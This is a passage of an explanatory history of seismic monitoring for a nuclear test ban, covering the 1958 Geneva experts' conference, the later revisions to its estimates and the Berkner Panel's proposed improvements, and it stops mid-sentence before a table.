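# Seismic verification of a nuclear test ban, the decoupling controversy, and what they suggest for verifying AI agreements

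## How an underground nuclear test is told from an earthquake

A nuclear test ban is an agreement between states not to set off nuclear explosions. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal talks on one in Geneva in October 1958, and much of the argument was over whether anyone could detect a secret explosion deep underground from a distance. A test in the air gives off light, pressure waves and radioactive debris, and the sound of a test at sea carries for thousands of kilometres. A deeply buried explosion can keep its debris in the rock, so that only the shaking of the ground is detectable from a distance, and earthquakes shake the ground every day. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judged in 2002 that underground is the best place to cheat on a test ban.

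In 1963 the three governments settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT), which left underground testing legal, partly because it was generally believed that seismology, the study of earthquakes and ground vibrations, could not verify a ban on it. Yet Richards and Zavales (1996) concluded in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that by the late 1960s seismologists had the capability the United States had wanted in 1963. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, came only in 1996, and people still dispute whether it can be verified. Without some seismology and a definition of "verifiable", it is hard to judge whether the evidence fell short all that time or the demands on it grew.

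### What a buried explosion does to the ground

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the number of tons or kilotons (kt, thousands of tons) of TNT that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13 kt, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress.

A buried nuclear bomb releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second. The rock next to it turns to gas, and a shock wave travels outward, crushing rock and weakening as it goes. Once the shock is too weak to break the rock, it squeezes it and the rock springs back. This motion travels on through the Earth as seismic waves, which carry only a small fraction of the bomb's energy. The fraction is largest when the bomb is in close contact with hard or water-soaked rock. Seismologists call such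 an explosion coupled, or tamped, and their estimates of what a network can detect normally assume a coupled explosion.

The fastest seismic waves are P-waves, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, much as sound does in air. S-waves shake the rock from side to side and travel about 60 percent as fast. Both pass through the Earth's interior. Surface waves travel along the ground, arrive last and usually leave the largest trace on the record.

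An explosion presses outward on all sides at once, so in theory it should produce almost only P-waves. An earthquake happens when two blocks of crust slip past each other. This shearing motion puts most of its energy into S-waves. The P-waves are about a fifth as strong as the S-waves, and they push in some directions and pull in others. The main tests for telling the two apart grew out of this contrast, from the early "first-motion" test, in which seismologists check whether the ground first moved upward at every station, to the later comparison of surface waves with P-waves. In practice, an uneven cavity or strain already stored in the rock adds S-waves to an explosion's signal, and in the early 1960s seismologists found that some explosions produced strong surface waves of a kind they had expected to be insignificant. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a purely theoretical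 test carried little weight after that until it had worked on actual records.

The location of the instruments also matters. P-waves that travel through the deep Earth lose little strength between about 2,500 and 9,000 km from the source, so a state can monitor a large country from outside its borders. Within roughly 2,000 km, stations also pick up regional waves, which travel through the crust and the rock just below it. These waves carry more high-frequency detail and reveal smaller events, but local geology distorts them. Recording them across the whole Soviet Union required instruments on Soviet soil, so disagreements about wave frequencies were often also about access.

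### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude. The body-wave magnitude, mb, comes from the P-wave:

mb = log(A/T) + B(d, h)

Here A is the largest vertical movement of the ground in the first few seconds of the P-wave, T is the wave's period (the time one oscillation takes), and B corrects for the distance d and depth h of the event. The logarithm is to base 10. Suppose two events occur at the same spot and one station records both, with the same period. The first moves the ground by 10 nanometres and the second by 100. The logarithm of 10 is 1 and that of 100 is 2, so the second event's magnitude is one unit higher. Each unit of magnitude means a tenfold change in amplitude. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, uses a similar formula. For both magnitudes, analysts average the results from many stations, because no single path through the Earth is typical.

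A magnitude is not yet a yield. The link between them is a formula that seismologists fit to explosions of known size:

m = a + b log Y

With the yield Y in kilotons, a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b sets how fast magnitude rises with yield. The value of a depends on the rock around the bomb, because dry, porous rock transmits less of the shock than hard or wet rock does. It also depends on the rock the waves travel through. Hot and perhaps partly molten rock under geologically young regions absorbs seismic energy, while old, cold, stable rock transmits it well, so the same bomb registers a higher magnitude in one country than in another. The value of b depends on how burial depth changes with yield. For explosions of different yields at the same depth, b is 1. But testers bury bigger bombs deeper to contain the debris, and the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive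 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives b as 0.75 for most past tests above about 1 kt.

With b at 0.75, ten times the yield produces waves only about 5.6 times as large. The National Academies put the waves from a 150 kt explosion at about 50 times those from 1 kt. Inferring yield from the size of the waves therefore magnifies errors. An error of 0.3 in a looks small on the magnitude scale but changes the inferred yield by a factor of 2.5. The Office of Technology Assessment roughly equated magnitude 4.0 with a coupled one-kiloton explosion in hard rock, but warned that the same magnitude can correspond to yields that differ by a factor of about ten, depending on the geology and how the tester placed the bomb.

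### Detection, location, identification and yield estimation

Monitoring consists of these four tasks. A claim that a network can "see" a one-kiloton test means little unless it is clear which task the speaker means.

Detection means noticing that a seismic event has occurred. Seismometers can register movements of a hundred-millionth of a centimetre, about the spacing of atoms, so the main obstacle is usually background noise from wind, ocean waves and traffic, which keep the ground in constant motion. Seismologists reduce this noise by choosing quiet sites, lowering instruments into boreholes and filtering out frequencies where the noise is strong. They also build arrays, which are clusters of seismometers spread over a few kilometres. A wave from a given direction reaches each sensor at a slightly different and predictable moment. Analysts shift the recordings by those delays and add them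 together, which reinforces the signal and largely cancels the noise, because the noise differs from sensor to sensor. In July 1985 a Norwegian array of 25 sensors, all within a circle 3 km across, recorded a Soviet explosion of 0.25 kt from 3,800 km away, with a signal about 30 times the noise.

The smallest explosion that can be detected depends on where it takes place. The CTBT's global sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes and above, according to a February 2026 statement by Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* quotes the statement. At known test sites, analysts can compare a new signal with records of earlier explosions there, which may lower the limit to a few tons, according to a 2020 report cited in the Arms Control Association's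 *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

To locate a seismic event, analysts must find its latitude, longitude, depth and time of origin. With four unknowns, they generally need P-wave arrival times from at least four stations. They must first work out which signals at different stations belong to the same event, which is hard because one good station records tens or hundreds of signals a day. They then adjust a trial position until the calculated arrival times match the observed ones as closely as possible. The result is an ellipse, usually drawn so that the event has a 95 percent chance of lying inside it.

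Identification means determining whether a seismic event was an explosion or an earthquake, and an accurate location is often enough to do this. The deepest nuclear explosions up to 1988 were about 2.5 km down and almost no borehole goes below 10 km, while many earthquakes start deeper than that. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that depth or an implausible position alone would rule out more than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as possible explosions. The rest have to be identified by comparing their seismic waves, which usually takes a clearer signal than detection does. The identification threshold for distant stations is therefore higher than the detection threshold, though the National Research Council notes that the two can coincide for nearby stations. A concentrated chemical explosion and a nuclear one of the same size produce very similar seismic waves,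 and better instruments would not change this. Proof that an explosion was nuclear has to come from other evidence, such as radioactive gas or an on-site inspection.

Yield estimation matters most under a treaty that permits tests up to a limit, such as the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), which set the limit at 150 kt. Seismologists express the uncertainty of an estimate as a factor, so a factor of two means that the true yield lies between half and double the estimate in 95% of cases. Some of the error varies randomly from test to test, and the rest is systematic, such as a wrong value of the constant a for a whole test site. Analysts can largely remove the systematic error by recording explosions of known yield at the site.

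### Why a lower threshold brings more suspects

Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. The Office of Technology Assessment gave these approximate yearly counts:

| Magnitude (mb) at or above | Worldwide | Soviet land areas |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 950 | 23 |
| 4.5 | 2,700 | 67 |
| 4.0 | 7,500 | 183 |
| 3.5 | 21,000 | 500 |
| 3.0 | 59,000 | 1,400 |
| 2.5 | 170,000 | 4,000 |

The number of earthquakes rises about eightfold with each one-unit drop in magnitude. If a method correctly identified 90 percent of earthquakes at any size, it would still leave about 18 unexplained events a year on Soviet territory above magnitude 4.0, and 140 above 3.0. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of all these events. In practice, the method would be less accurate for smaller events because weak signals are harder to read, and industrial blasts would also have to be distinguished from nuclear tests.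 In the 1980s, about 20 American mines each fired charges of around 0.2 kt tens of times a year.

This is why arguments about a test ban so often became arguments about the number of inspections. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account of the 1958 experts' conference written for the CIA's in-house journal, Scoville (1959) expected perhaps 100 inspection requests a year, even if inspectors ignored every seismic event below the equivalent of 5 kt.

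### What counts as adequate

No network catches every violation, so anyone who calls a treaty verifiable is applying a standard of adequacy, stated or not. That standard has three parts: the smallest violation that monitoring must catch, how reliably it must do so, and the evasion methods against which it must still work. The 1958 experts specified the first two when they agreed on a system meant to identify at least 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kt. Critics such as the physicist Edward Teller soon objected that the experts had not discussed deliberate evasion.

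Seismologists can say what a monitoring network will detect, but their expertise can't settle how much it ought to detect. The Office of Technology Assessment compared a treaty to a frozen river that neither side may cross. How thin the ice must be to deter someone depends on how deep the water is and what lies on the far bank, just as the risk of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the consequences of being caught and the possible gain. Richards and Zavales trace the confusion between the technical and political questions back to 1958, when governments asked technical experts to settle what was "essentially political in nature". Monitors and cheats also judge a network's ability to detect tests differently. A monitor may claim only those events that four stations would detect nine times out of ten, while a cheat has to worry that even one station might get a clear signal.

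Over the decades, people who said a test ban had become harder or easier to verify were describing at least three different kinds of change.

Estimates of what a seismic network can detect sometimes change because an error is corrected. For years analysts overstated the magnitudes of small events, because stations where the signal sank below the noise reported nothing and only those with unusually strong readings entered the average. In the late 1970s seismologists showed that the small events they were detecting were 0.2 to 0.4 magnitude units smaller than they had thought. American networks had therefore been detecting explosions down to about half the supposed size. This revision corrected a mistake about the instruments and did not reflect a change in what anyone required of a treaty. A correction can also show that a network is weaker than its designers believed.

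A newly proposed evasion method doesn't change the estimates for ordinary tests, but it adds to what monitoring must be able to counter. The leading example is decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The idea dates from 1959, and the National Research Council notes that experts still disagree about it. Such a proposal should be judged on whether the method works, up to what yield, and whether a state could carry it out unnoticed. If it does work, the earlier standard had a gap that is reasonable to close. The case for changing the standard weakens if critics keep citing the method at yields where the evidence indicates that it fails.

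The third kind of change is a raised standard, which requires verifiers to detect smaller violations, reach higher confidence or counter a more demanding set of assumed tricks. Moving the goalposts means raising the standard after evidence has met the earlier one. This does not by itself prove bad faith, since a government may learn that smaller tests matter more than it had supposed. The phrase applies only if the treaty stays the same, because a ban on all explosions is harder to verify with seismology than a 150 kt limit.

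The Office of Technology Assessment described a case that nearly fits the definition. In 1974 US officials accepted a factor of two as precise enough for measuring Soviet yields under the TTBT, and seismology was thought to achieve it. By 1988 the accepted figure was 1.3, the precision claimed for a new on-site technique that the US administration was promoting. Many observers believed this was why the figure changed. Some of the tightening came from a change in the confidence level. The factor of two originally referred to 90 percent confidence, but analysts later switched to 95 percent because it corresponds to two standard deviations and was more convenient.

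## Experts agree on a control system from a single test (1957–1958)

Public pressure for a test ban grew out of fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that atmospheric explosions spread around the world. In 1954, debris from Bravo, a 15-megaton (15,000 kt) American test, fell on a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more cancer deaths if such tests continued. Teller, a leading advocate of new nuclear weapons, replied that cigarettes shortened lives far more than fallout did.

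At disarmament talks in London in 1957, the Soviet Union said it would accept an international system's monitoring stations, called control posts, on its territory. It wanted a test ban as a separate agreement, while the Western powers wanted one only as a step towards wider disarmament.

Fallout also pushed testing underground. In 1956 American testers waited up to three weeks for winds that would keep debris away from people nearby. On 19 September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7 kt explosion under the Nevada Test Site and the first nuclear test to keep all its radioactive products in the rock. For the next year, all public knowledge of the seismic signal from an underground nuclear explosion came from Rainier.

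### What Rainier could and could not show

Rainier was meant to find out whether testers could avoid fallout. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the negotiations that draws on interviews with many of the participants, describes the test as hastily scheduled and lightly instrumented. But officials had announced it in advance, and seismologists volunteered to listen for it without government money. Stations up to about 650 miles (1,050 km) away recorded it, as did two farther away.

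The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, nevertheless announced that no station beyond 250 miles (400 km) had detected the explosion. Scientists who knew this was wrong protested, and the AEC raised the figure to 3,700 km because a station near Fairbanks, Alaska, had recorded the explosion.

The first figure was wrong, but the corrected one made detection look easier than it was. Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan record for that day contains many other signals about as large as Rainier's. Around ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves of that size. An analyst in Fairbanks who didn't know when to look would have had no reason to single out the explosion.

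Rainier was also the only buried test that anyone had looked for on the ground. Investigators knew exactly where the bomb had gone off but took more than two months to find radioactive material. They were working cautiously on a first attempt, but an inspection team in a foreign country would start with much less information.

### The Bethe Panel

In January 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that testing was damaging the country's reputation abroad. James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, offered to have the technical questions studied. The physicist Hans Bethe chaired the resulting panel, whose members came from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the AEC and the CIA. Seismologists advised the panel but were not members.

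According to Richards and Zavales, the panel found that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to 1 or 2 kt. The partly declassified report that the panel sent to the National Security Council in March 1958 instead calls for about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, and bases its seismic estimates on about 45 in the Soviet Union. About 2,500 earth tremors a year in the two countries exceeded a size that is still classified. The stations could positively identify 88 percent of these as earthquakes, which left about 300 unexplained. Above a larger size, also classified, only about 35 would remain. That April, Dulles told reporters that more than 24 posts would be needed, which is close to the figure Richards and Zavales give.

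Other estimates varied even more. One scientist told a Senate subcommittee that ten stations in the Soviet Union would be enough, while the seismologist Frank Press thought that even a hundred might miss some explosions of 2 kt or more. Much of this disagreement arose because nobody had settled how small an explosion the network had to detect.

The panel acknowledged how little it knew. It warned in its report that another site might transmit much less of the shock than Rainier's had, making a bomb look smaller than it was, and it recommended further nuclear tests to find out. The network was designed to identify violations with high probability, but the panel noted that enforcement might require only enough risk of exposure to deter the Soviet Union. The CIA's member, Herbert Scoville, who later described the Geneva conference, thought that far fewer stations would be enough to deter it.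 Little of this got much attention from the National Security Council, which, Jacobson and Stein report, spent about 40 minutes on the military effects of a ban and about five on detection.

Teller complained, inaccurately, that the panel had completely ignored deliberate evasion. The table of contents in the copy forwarded by the President's Science Advisory Committee (1958) lists an appendix by Bethe and the physicist Harold Brown on concealing underground tests. But there had been almost no experiments on concealment, and Jacobson and Stein, writing before the report was public, doubted that the panel could have offered more than hasty assumptions and theoretical calculations.

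### A technical conference with a political purpose

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick, but he needed a better answer. On 8 April he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing that technical experts from both sides study how to monitor a ban. Dulles, who apparently drafted the letter, thought Khrushchev was very unlikely to accept.

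A second letter, on 28 April, described such studies as "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviet government took this to mean that a ban would follow once the experts had settled the details, but the American government meant that the experts would find out whether a ban was feasible. The State Department had sent the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the AEC, and nobody had planned for a Soviet acceptance, which came on 9 May. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), Eisenhower insisted that the talks would be "without commitment" on whether to suspend tests.

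The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July. The Western scientists came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the Eastern scientists from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. James Fisk, a physicist and vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western side. Its only American diplomats were three advisers of junior or middle rank. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included Semen Tsarapkin, one of the country's most senior diplomats. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could clearly see that he had a large part in deciding the Eastern position.

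The American government chose its scientific delegates partly for their political views, though Dulles told the press that they would treat detection as a "purely scientific technical matter" and would need no political guidance. The historian Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes the three delegates as an opponent of a ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman. The head of the AEC had proposed Teller, but withdrew the name when others objected.

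The delegates also had no instructions on how large a secret explosion the United States could accept missing, which was the guidance they most needed. Several scientists had urged the administration to decide this, but it never did, so it left the decision to the delegation.

### The first-motion test

The conference agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and at sea. Underground explosions were much harder, and the method the experts chose for identifying them largely determined the size of the whole network.

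That method was the first-motion test, the only one Western seismologists regarded as proven. An explosion should first move the ground upward at every station, while an earthquake should first move it downward in at least some places. One clear downward first motion therefore identifies an event as an earthquake. If the first motion is upward at every station, the event may have been an explosion, but it could also have been an earthquake that pushed outward in the direction of every station.

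More stations reduce that ambiguity. If an earthquake were equally likely to move the ground up or down at each station, five stations would all record upward motion in only one of 32 earthquakes. Real earthquakes are less random than this, so the stations also have to be well spread around the event. The signal has to be strong too, because the first movement is often small. If noise hides it, an analyst can mistake the next swing, which goes the opposite way, for the first. The experts decided that identifying 90 percent of earthquakes required a clear first motion at five or more suitably placed stations.

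The Soviet scientists were consistently more optimistic about seismology than the Western ones. They argued from theory and records of TNT explosions, while the Americans relied on Rainier. Scoville, who advised the Western delegation, recalled the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov saying that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. The conference ended with a compromise that was more optimistic than the original American presentation but consistent with the Rainier data.

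Neither side told the other what its own detection system could do. Fedorov tried to impress the conference by giving the times of 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer, of which the AEC had announced only 14. The Americans had planned 32, but two had failed to go off. So the Western scientists concluded that the Soviet list had come from something other than detecting the explosions, perhaps intercepted radio messages.

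### From 650 stations to 170

Fedorov proposed a network of 100 to 110 control posts, spaced mainly to detect the sound of explosions in the air. Existing earthquake observatories would help with underground events. The Western experts refused to depend on observatories run entirely by a possible violator. An operator could reverse a seismograph's record by switching a few wires, so that an explosion's upward motion looked like the downward motion of an earthquake.

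Brown worked out a Western alternative with Richard Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded largely by the US Air Force. They required clear first motions at five stations and a 90 percent chance of detecting and identifying a 1 kt explosion, which would need about 650 stations. The Americans were careful to call it an analysis and not a proposal, and Fedorov made clear that his government would never accept it.

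On 5 August Sir William Penney, who led the British scientists, presented a third design. He used the same reasoning as Brown and Latter, but his network had to identify events reliably at 5 kt instead of 1 kt.

| Design | Control posts | Estimated performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | Identifies 5% of explosions of 1 kt, 50% at 5 kt and 90% at 20 kt (Western estimate) |
| Latter and Brown | About 650 | Identifies 90% of explosions of 1 kt |
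| Penney | About 170 on land, plus ships | Identifies about 90% of earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt, but few of those equivalent to 1 kt |

Raising the threshold removed almost three-quarters of the stations, and Scoville's account suggests that the Western delegation raised it for that reason. The Soviet side had insisted from the beginning on discussing explosions as small as 1 kt, and the Western side moved to 5 kt when the 1 kt network proved impossibly large. At 5 kt, the Western criteria gave a number of posts that the Soviet Union might accept, but there was no seismological reason to set the limit there.

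Barth argues that science and politics are inseparable in disputes of this kind. His main evidence is from 1959, when the two delegations interpreted the same records along national lines, but the choice of 5 kt in 1958 supports him at least as well. Whether the United States could accept undetected tests below that yield was a political question. Fisk seems to have recognised this. He suggested a report describing all three designs and leaving governments to choose, but Fedorov would accept only a report with a single system. Fisk then urgently asked Washington whether Penney's design left an acceptable risk, but got no assurance that it did. On 11 August the two sides still agreed to recommend a system based on that design.

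The experts had agreed on a standard and both governments negotiated from it, but no American official with the authority to judge the standard good enough had done so. This complicates any later charge that the United States unfairly changed its requirements.

The final report recommended 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten on ships. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, a news summary from that September, lists 24 posts in North America, 6 in Europe, 37 in Asia, 7 in Australia, 16 each in South America and Africa, 4 in Antarctica and 60 on islands. The posts would be about 1,000 km apart in earthquake zones and 1,700 km apart in quieter continental areas. Each would have about 30 specialists, and Penney's design gave each a small array of about ten seismometers. Scoville expected 15 to 20 posts in the Soviet Union, and considered their acceptance a major concession by a government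 deeply suspicious of foreign observers.

### The unidentified tenth

The experts concluded that it was "technically feasible" to set up "a workable and effective control system", with the capabilities and limitations described in their report. The most important limitation is in the wording of the seismic estimate. The system would "identify as being of natural origin about 90 percent of the continental earthquakes" equivalent to 5 kt, so the 90 percent refers to earthquakes cleared of suspicion, not explosions caught. If the first-motion test worked as intended, a secret explosion would never produce the downward motion that cleared an event, so it would always be among the events that were not cleared.

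The experts expected 20 to 100 such unidentified events a year. According to Richards and Zavales, the lower number was the Soviet estimate and the higher one the American. Inspectors would have to visit the site to prove that any of these events was a bomb. Scoville wrote that the network would locate an event to within about five miles, which leaves a search area of roughly 200 square kilometres. Inspectors would look there for recent tunnelling, supply traffic and instruments, and might eventually have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

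The system therefore depended on who could order an inspection, and the report was vague about this. The West had wanted any unexplained signal above a set size to trigger an inspection automatically. The Soviet side had wanted the control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. Under the agreed text, the control organisation "can send an inspection group to the site of this event". Western readers could take this as a right to inspect every unidentified event, and Soviet readers as permission that a veto might block. Scoville thought Soviet acceptance of inspection was perhaps the most important political concession of the conference, but his confidence in the system depended on later negotiators safeguarding the principle.

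The staffing of the posts was also unsettled. Fedorov suggested that one or two foreign controllers at each post would be enough. The Western delegation declined to discuss the subject because it considered it political, although it had already argued that a host country might tamper with the instruments.

### Did the experts assume a cheater?

Teller and other critics objected that the conference had ignored deliberate evasion and had not stated the system's limitations strongly enough. Teller thought a cheat would have the advantage over inspectors, as bootleggers do over the police.

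The experts had discussed some kinds of cheating. The argument about reversed wires assumed a dishonest host, and several American scientists described ways of shielding a test or making it harder to identify. The Soviet delegates played down these ideas, and the report mentioned them only in passing. Bethe presented a paper arguing that decoupling an explosion could not greatly weaken its seismic waves, but he reversed this position the following year. The capability estimates did not account for a tester who tried to reduce the signal.

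So Teller had found a real gap, though he overstated it. But scientists could not answer the objection as he put it in 1958, because he named no method they could test and no yield up to which it would work. A critic could make the same complaint about any monitoring system.

Many observers believed that the Soviet Union had manoeuvred the United States into accepting a ban. Scoville went to Geneva with colleagues who suspected that it planned to keep testing in secret, but he reported that all the Western representatives he discussed this with had changed their minds. His best evidence was that the Soviet delegation had pressed for a network sensitive to 1 kt, when a government planning to evade the system would have welcomed a higher threshold. The inference is reasonable, but it is better evidence of Soviet intentions in 1958 than of what a later Soviet government might do.

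The conference closed on 21 August with a unanimous report. *Time* magazine called the recommended system "nearly trickproof", a much stronger claim than the experts had made. On 22 August Eisenhower announced that supervision of a ban "would be technically possible" and that the United States was ready to negotiate. He proposed that talks begin on 31 October and offered to stop American tests for a year from that date if the Soviet Union also refrained. Before that date, the United States set off several more underground nuclear explosions in Nevada, which gave seismologists their first chance to check the numbers they had drawn from Rainier.

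## New Nevada data and the dispute over suspicious earthquakes (1959–1960)

Just before the talks, the United States carried out a test series called Hardtack II. The Defense Nuclear Agency counted 37 events in the series, all in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October 1958. Eight of the explosions were underground, and two of these, Logan and Blanca, gave signals strong enough to show how well a monitoring network might perform. Logan was a 5 kt explosion on 16 October, and Blanca was a 19 kt explosion on 30 October, the day before the talks opened. American seismologists could now work from three explosions instead of one, but all three were at the same site and in the same volcanic rock, tuff.

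### Why the number of suspects rose

At the 1958 conference, the experts had taken Rainier's magnitude to be 4.25, plus or minus 0.4, which was the average from seven permanent stations. Analysts had left out three other stations within the same radius that had recorded no signal.

All ten stations and seven temporary ones recorded Logan and Blanca. According to Jacobson and Stein, the original seven stations alone gave magnitudes of 4.6 for Logan and 5.0 for Blanca, while all 17 together gave 4.4 and 4.8, so the original seven read about 0.2 too high. Analysts concluded that those seven stations had overstated Rainier's magnitude by a similar amount and lowered it to 4.06. This was an early case of the bias that seismologists found in their worldwide figures in the late 1970s.

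A drop of 0.19 in magnitude means waves about two-thirds as large. An explosion of a given yield therefore resembled a smaller earthquake than the experts had assumed. Smaller earthquakes are more common, so the US government roughly doubled its estimate of how many earthquakes a year were equivalent to an explosion of any given yield.

The new records also weakened the first-motion test. The first movement of the ground was smaller than expected, especially at stations more than 2,000 km away. In 1958 the experts had assumed that analysts could read its direction if it was twice as large as the background noise, but American scientists now thought it had to be three times as large as the noise.

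The two findings compounded each other. Suppose 1,000 earthquakes a year resemble a 5 kt explosion. On the 1958 estimate, the network would identify 900 of them and leave 100 under suspicion. The American government now expected twice as many such earthquakes and at least ten times as many unidentified ones, which in this example means at least 1,000 out of 2,000. Doubling the number of earthquakes would alone have left only 200 unidentified, so most of the increase came from the weaker first motions, although much of the later argument was about Rainier's magnitude.

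### How the news reached Geneva

Government scientists first described the results to the American and British negotiators in a one-hour briefing in late 1958. Nobody there thought the results were very significant, because the changes were within experimental error. A panel of seismologists then reviewed the data, and by the end of December officials in Washington were treating the results as a serious problem.

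The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records senior officials discussing the seismologists' conclusion that what the experts had said about 5 kt explosions applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". The seismologists admitted that their data were inadequate. Fisk, who had led the Western scientists in 1958, said that the network's ability to detect explosions had changed little and that the problem was identifying them. He also warned that further tests might raise or lower the estimates.

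Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, asked how airtight a control system had to be. A Defense Department official replied that random inspections would protect the country fairly well, but nobody named a yield that the United States could accept missing. A paper from the President's Science Advisory Committee suggested that a treaty might permit underground tests below a limit of from 1 to 20 kt, depending on its purpose and the acceptable risk. The AEC had already proposed banning only atmospheric tests for the time being.

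On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin, now his Soviet counterpart, about the new data. He said the network would reliably identify events only above about 20 kt, and that keeping the limit at 5 kt would take far more stations. The United States had lowered its estimate of what the network could do, but had not raised the standard the experts had agreed on.

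Wadsworth had no remedy to propose. Eisenhower wanted the facts disclosed, and opponents of a ban would probably have leaked them anyway. According to Jacobson and Stein, some State Department officials also doubted that the government could agree on reasonable changes to the network. Tsarapkin accused the Americans of seeking ten times as many inspections as the experts had envisaged. That month, Herter acknowledged in *Letter From Herter to Killian* that people abroad saw the move as a sign that the United States wanted to prevent an agreement.

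### Romney's estimate and what became of it

On 28 January Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who had led the evaluation of the data, told a Senate subcommittee that he expected 700 to 3,000 unidentified events a year worldwide at 5 kt or more, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. (Jacobson and Stein give the upper figure as 600.) The experts had expected 20 to 100 a year. Romney described the increase as roughly fifteenfold, though his range is about 30 times theirs.

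By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales write, it was clear that the true number for the Soviet Union and China was "approximately zero". They trace the error to three of Romney's assumptions:

- **The number of earthquakes.** He put the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above at about 20,000 a year worldwide. The later figure is about 7,500.
- **The sensitivity of the network.** He thought the network proposed in 1958 would work reliably only down to a magnitude of 4 to 4.5. Richards and Zavales put the limit at 3 to 3.5, even for a sparser network.
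- **The link between magnitude and yield.** He apparently used a formula based on the Nevada tests, which understated the magnitude of explosions elsewhere.

The effect of the last assumption can be worked out from the formulas. With m for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, Romney's relation was

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

To find the yield that corresponds to magnitude 4.75, subtract 3.9, which leaves 0.85, and divide by 2/3, which gives 1.275. This is the logarithm of the yield, so the yield is 10 to the power 1.275, or about 19 kt. The same steps with two relations that seismologists published later, one for Nevada and one for the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, give very different answers:

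| Relation | Magnitude of a 5 kt explosion | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Used in 1959: m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | 4.37 | About 19 kt |
| Nevada, published 1981: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 4.49 | About 10 kt |
| Semipalatinsk, published 1992: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.97 | About 2.5 kt |

A 5 kt explosion at Semipalatinsk would thus have registered about 0.6 units higher than Romney's relation implied. The Office of Technology Assessment's later counts imply that about 90 earthquakes a year on Soviet land reach magnitude 4.37, but only about 25 reach 4.97. Even 90, which counts all earthquakes whether or not they could be identified, is below Romney's minimum of 100 unidentified ones, though his figure also covered China. The stronger signal depends on the rock at the site, however, and a Soviet tester trying to hide an explosion could have looked for rock that produced a weaker one.

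The gap between Romney's estimate and zero is partly due to later advances in seismology. He was estimating what a network could do with the first-motion test, and by the 1970s seismologists had better ways to identify explosions. They had also found the first-motion test very unreliable, so the Americans were right in 1959 to trust it less. The revised magnitude for Rainier was also sound. The Nevada relation published in 1981 gives a magnitude of 4.11 for a 1.7 kt explosion, much closer to the revised 4.06 than to the original 4.25.

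The Hardtack II findings about Nevada therefore held up fairly well. The serious error was to combine them with poor earthquake counts and apply the result to the rest of the world. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who advised the government on the test ban, told Congress in April 1960 that good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. He added that the uncertainty in extending them to the Soviet Union was larger than the whole change caused by Hardtack II, and that the United States had probably overemphasised the issue. A figure such as 3,000 suspicious events a year showed little of that uncertainty.

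### The Berkner Panel's remedies

In late December 1958 Killian, the president's science adviser, had asked another panel whether the network could be improved without adding staffed posts. Lloyd Berkner, who headed an association of research universities, chaired the panel. Unlike the Bethe Panel, it had seismologists among its 14 members.

The panel first met the day after Wadsworth spoke to Tsarapkin. Its preliminary findings, in the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, were encouraging. It identified four promising improvements:

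- **Larger arrays.** Increasing the number of seismometers at each post from 10 to 100 would make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times stronger relative to the noise.
- **Surface waves.** Comparing different kinds of surface wave would identify at least a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more.
- **Deep boreholes.** Placing seismometers thousands of feet underground might improve the detection of small signals about tenfold, if engineers could make the instruments work there.
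- **Unmanned stations.** Automatic stations 170 km apart in earthquake zones would record a clear first motion from a 1 kt explosion at about nine places.

The unmanned stations offered the largest gain but would have been the hardest to arrange. Each staffed post would need about 35 of them. The equipment for each unmanned station would cost $10,000 to $30,000, and someone would have to visit every month or two. The panel warned that a host country might sometimes feed the stations false signals. In its final report in March, the panel estimated that such a network could identify 98 percent of events equivalent to 1 kt.

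That report also estimated how many earthquakes would remain unidentified worldwide each year:

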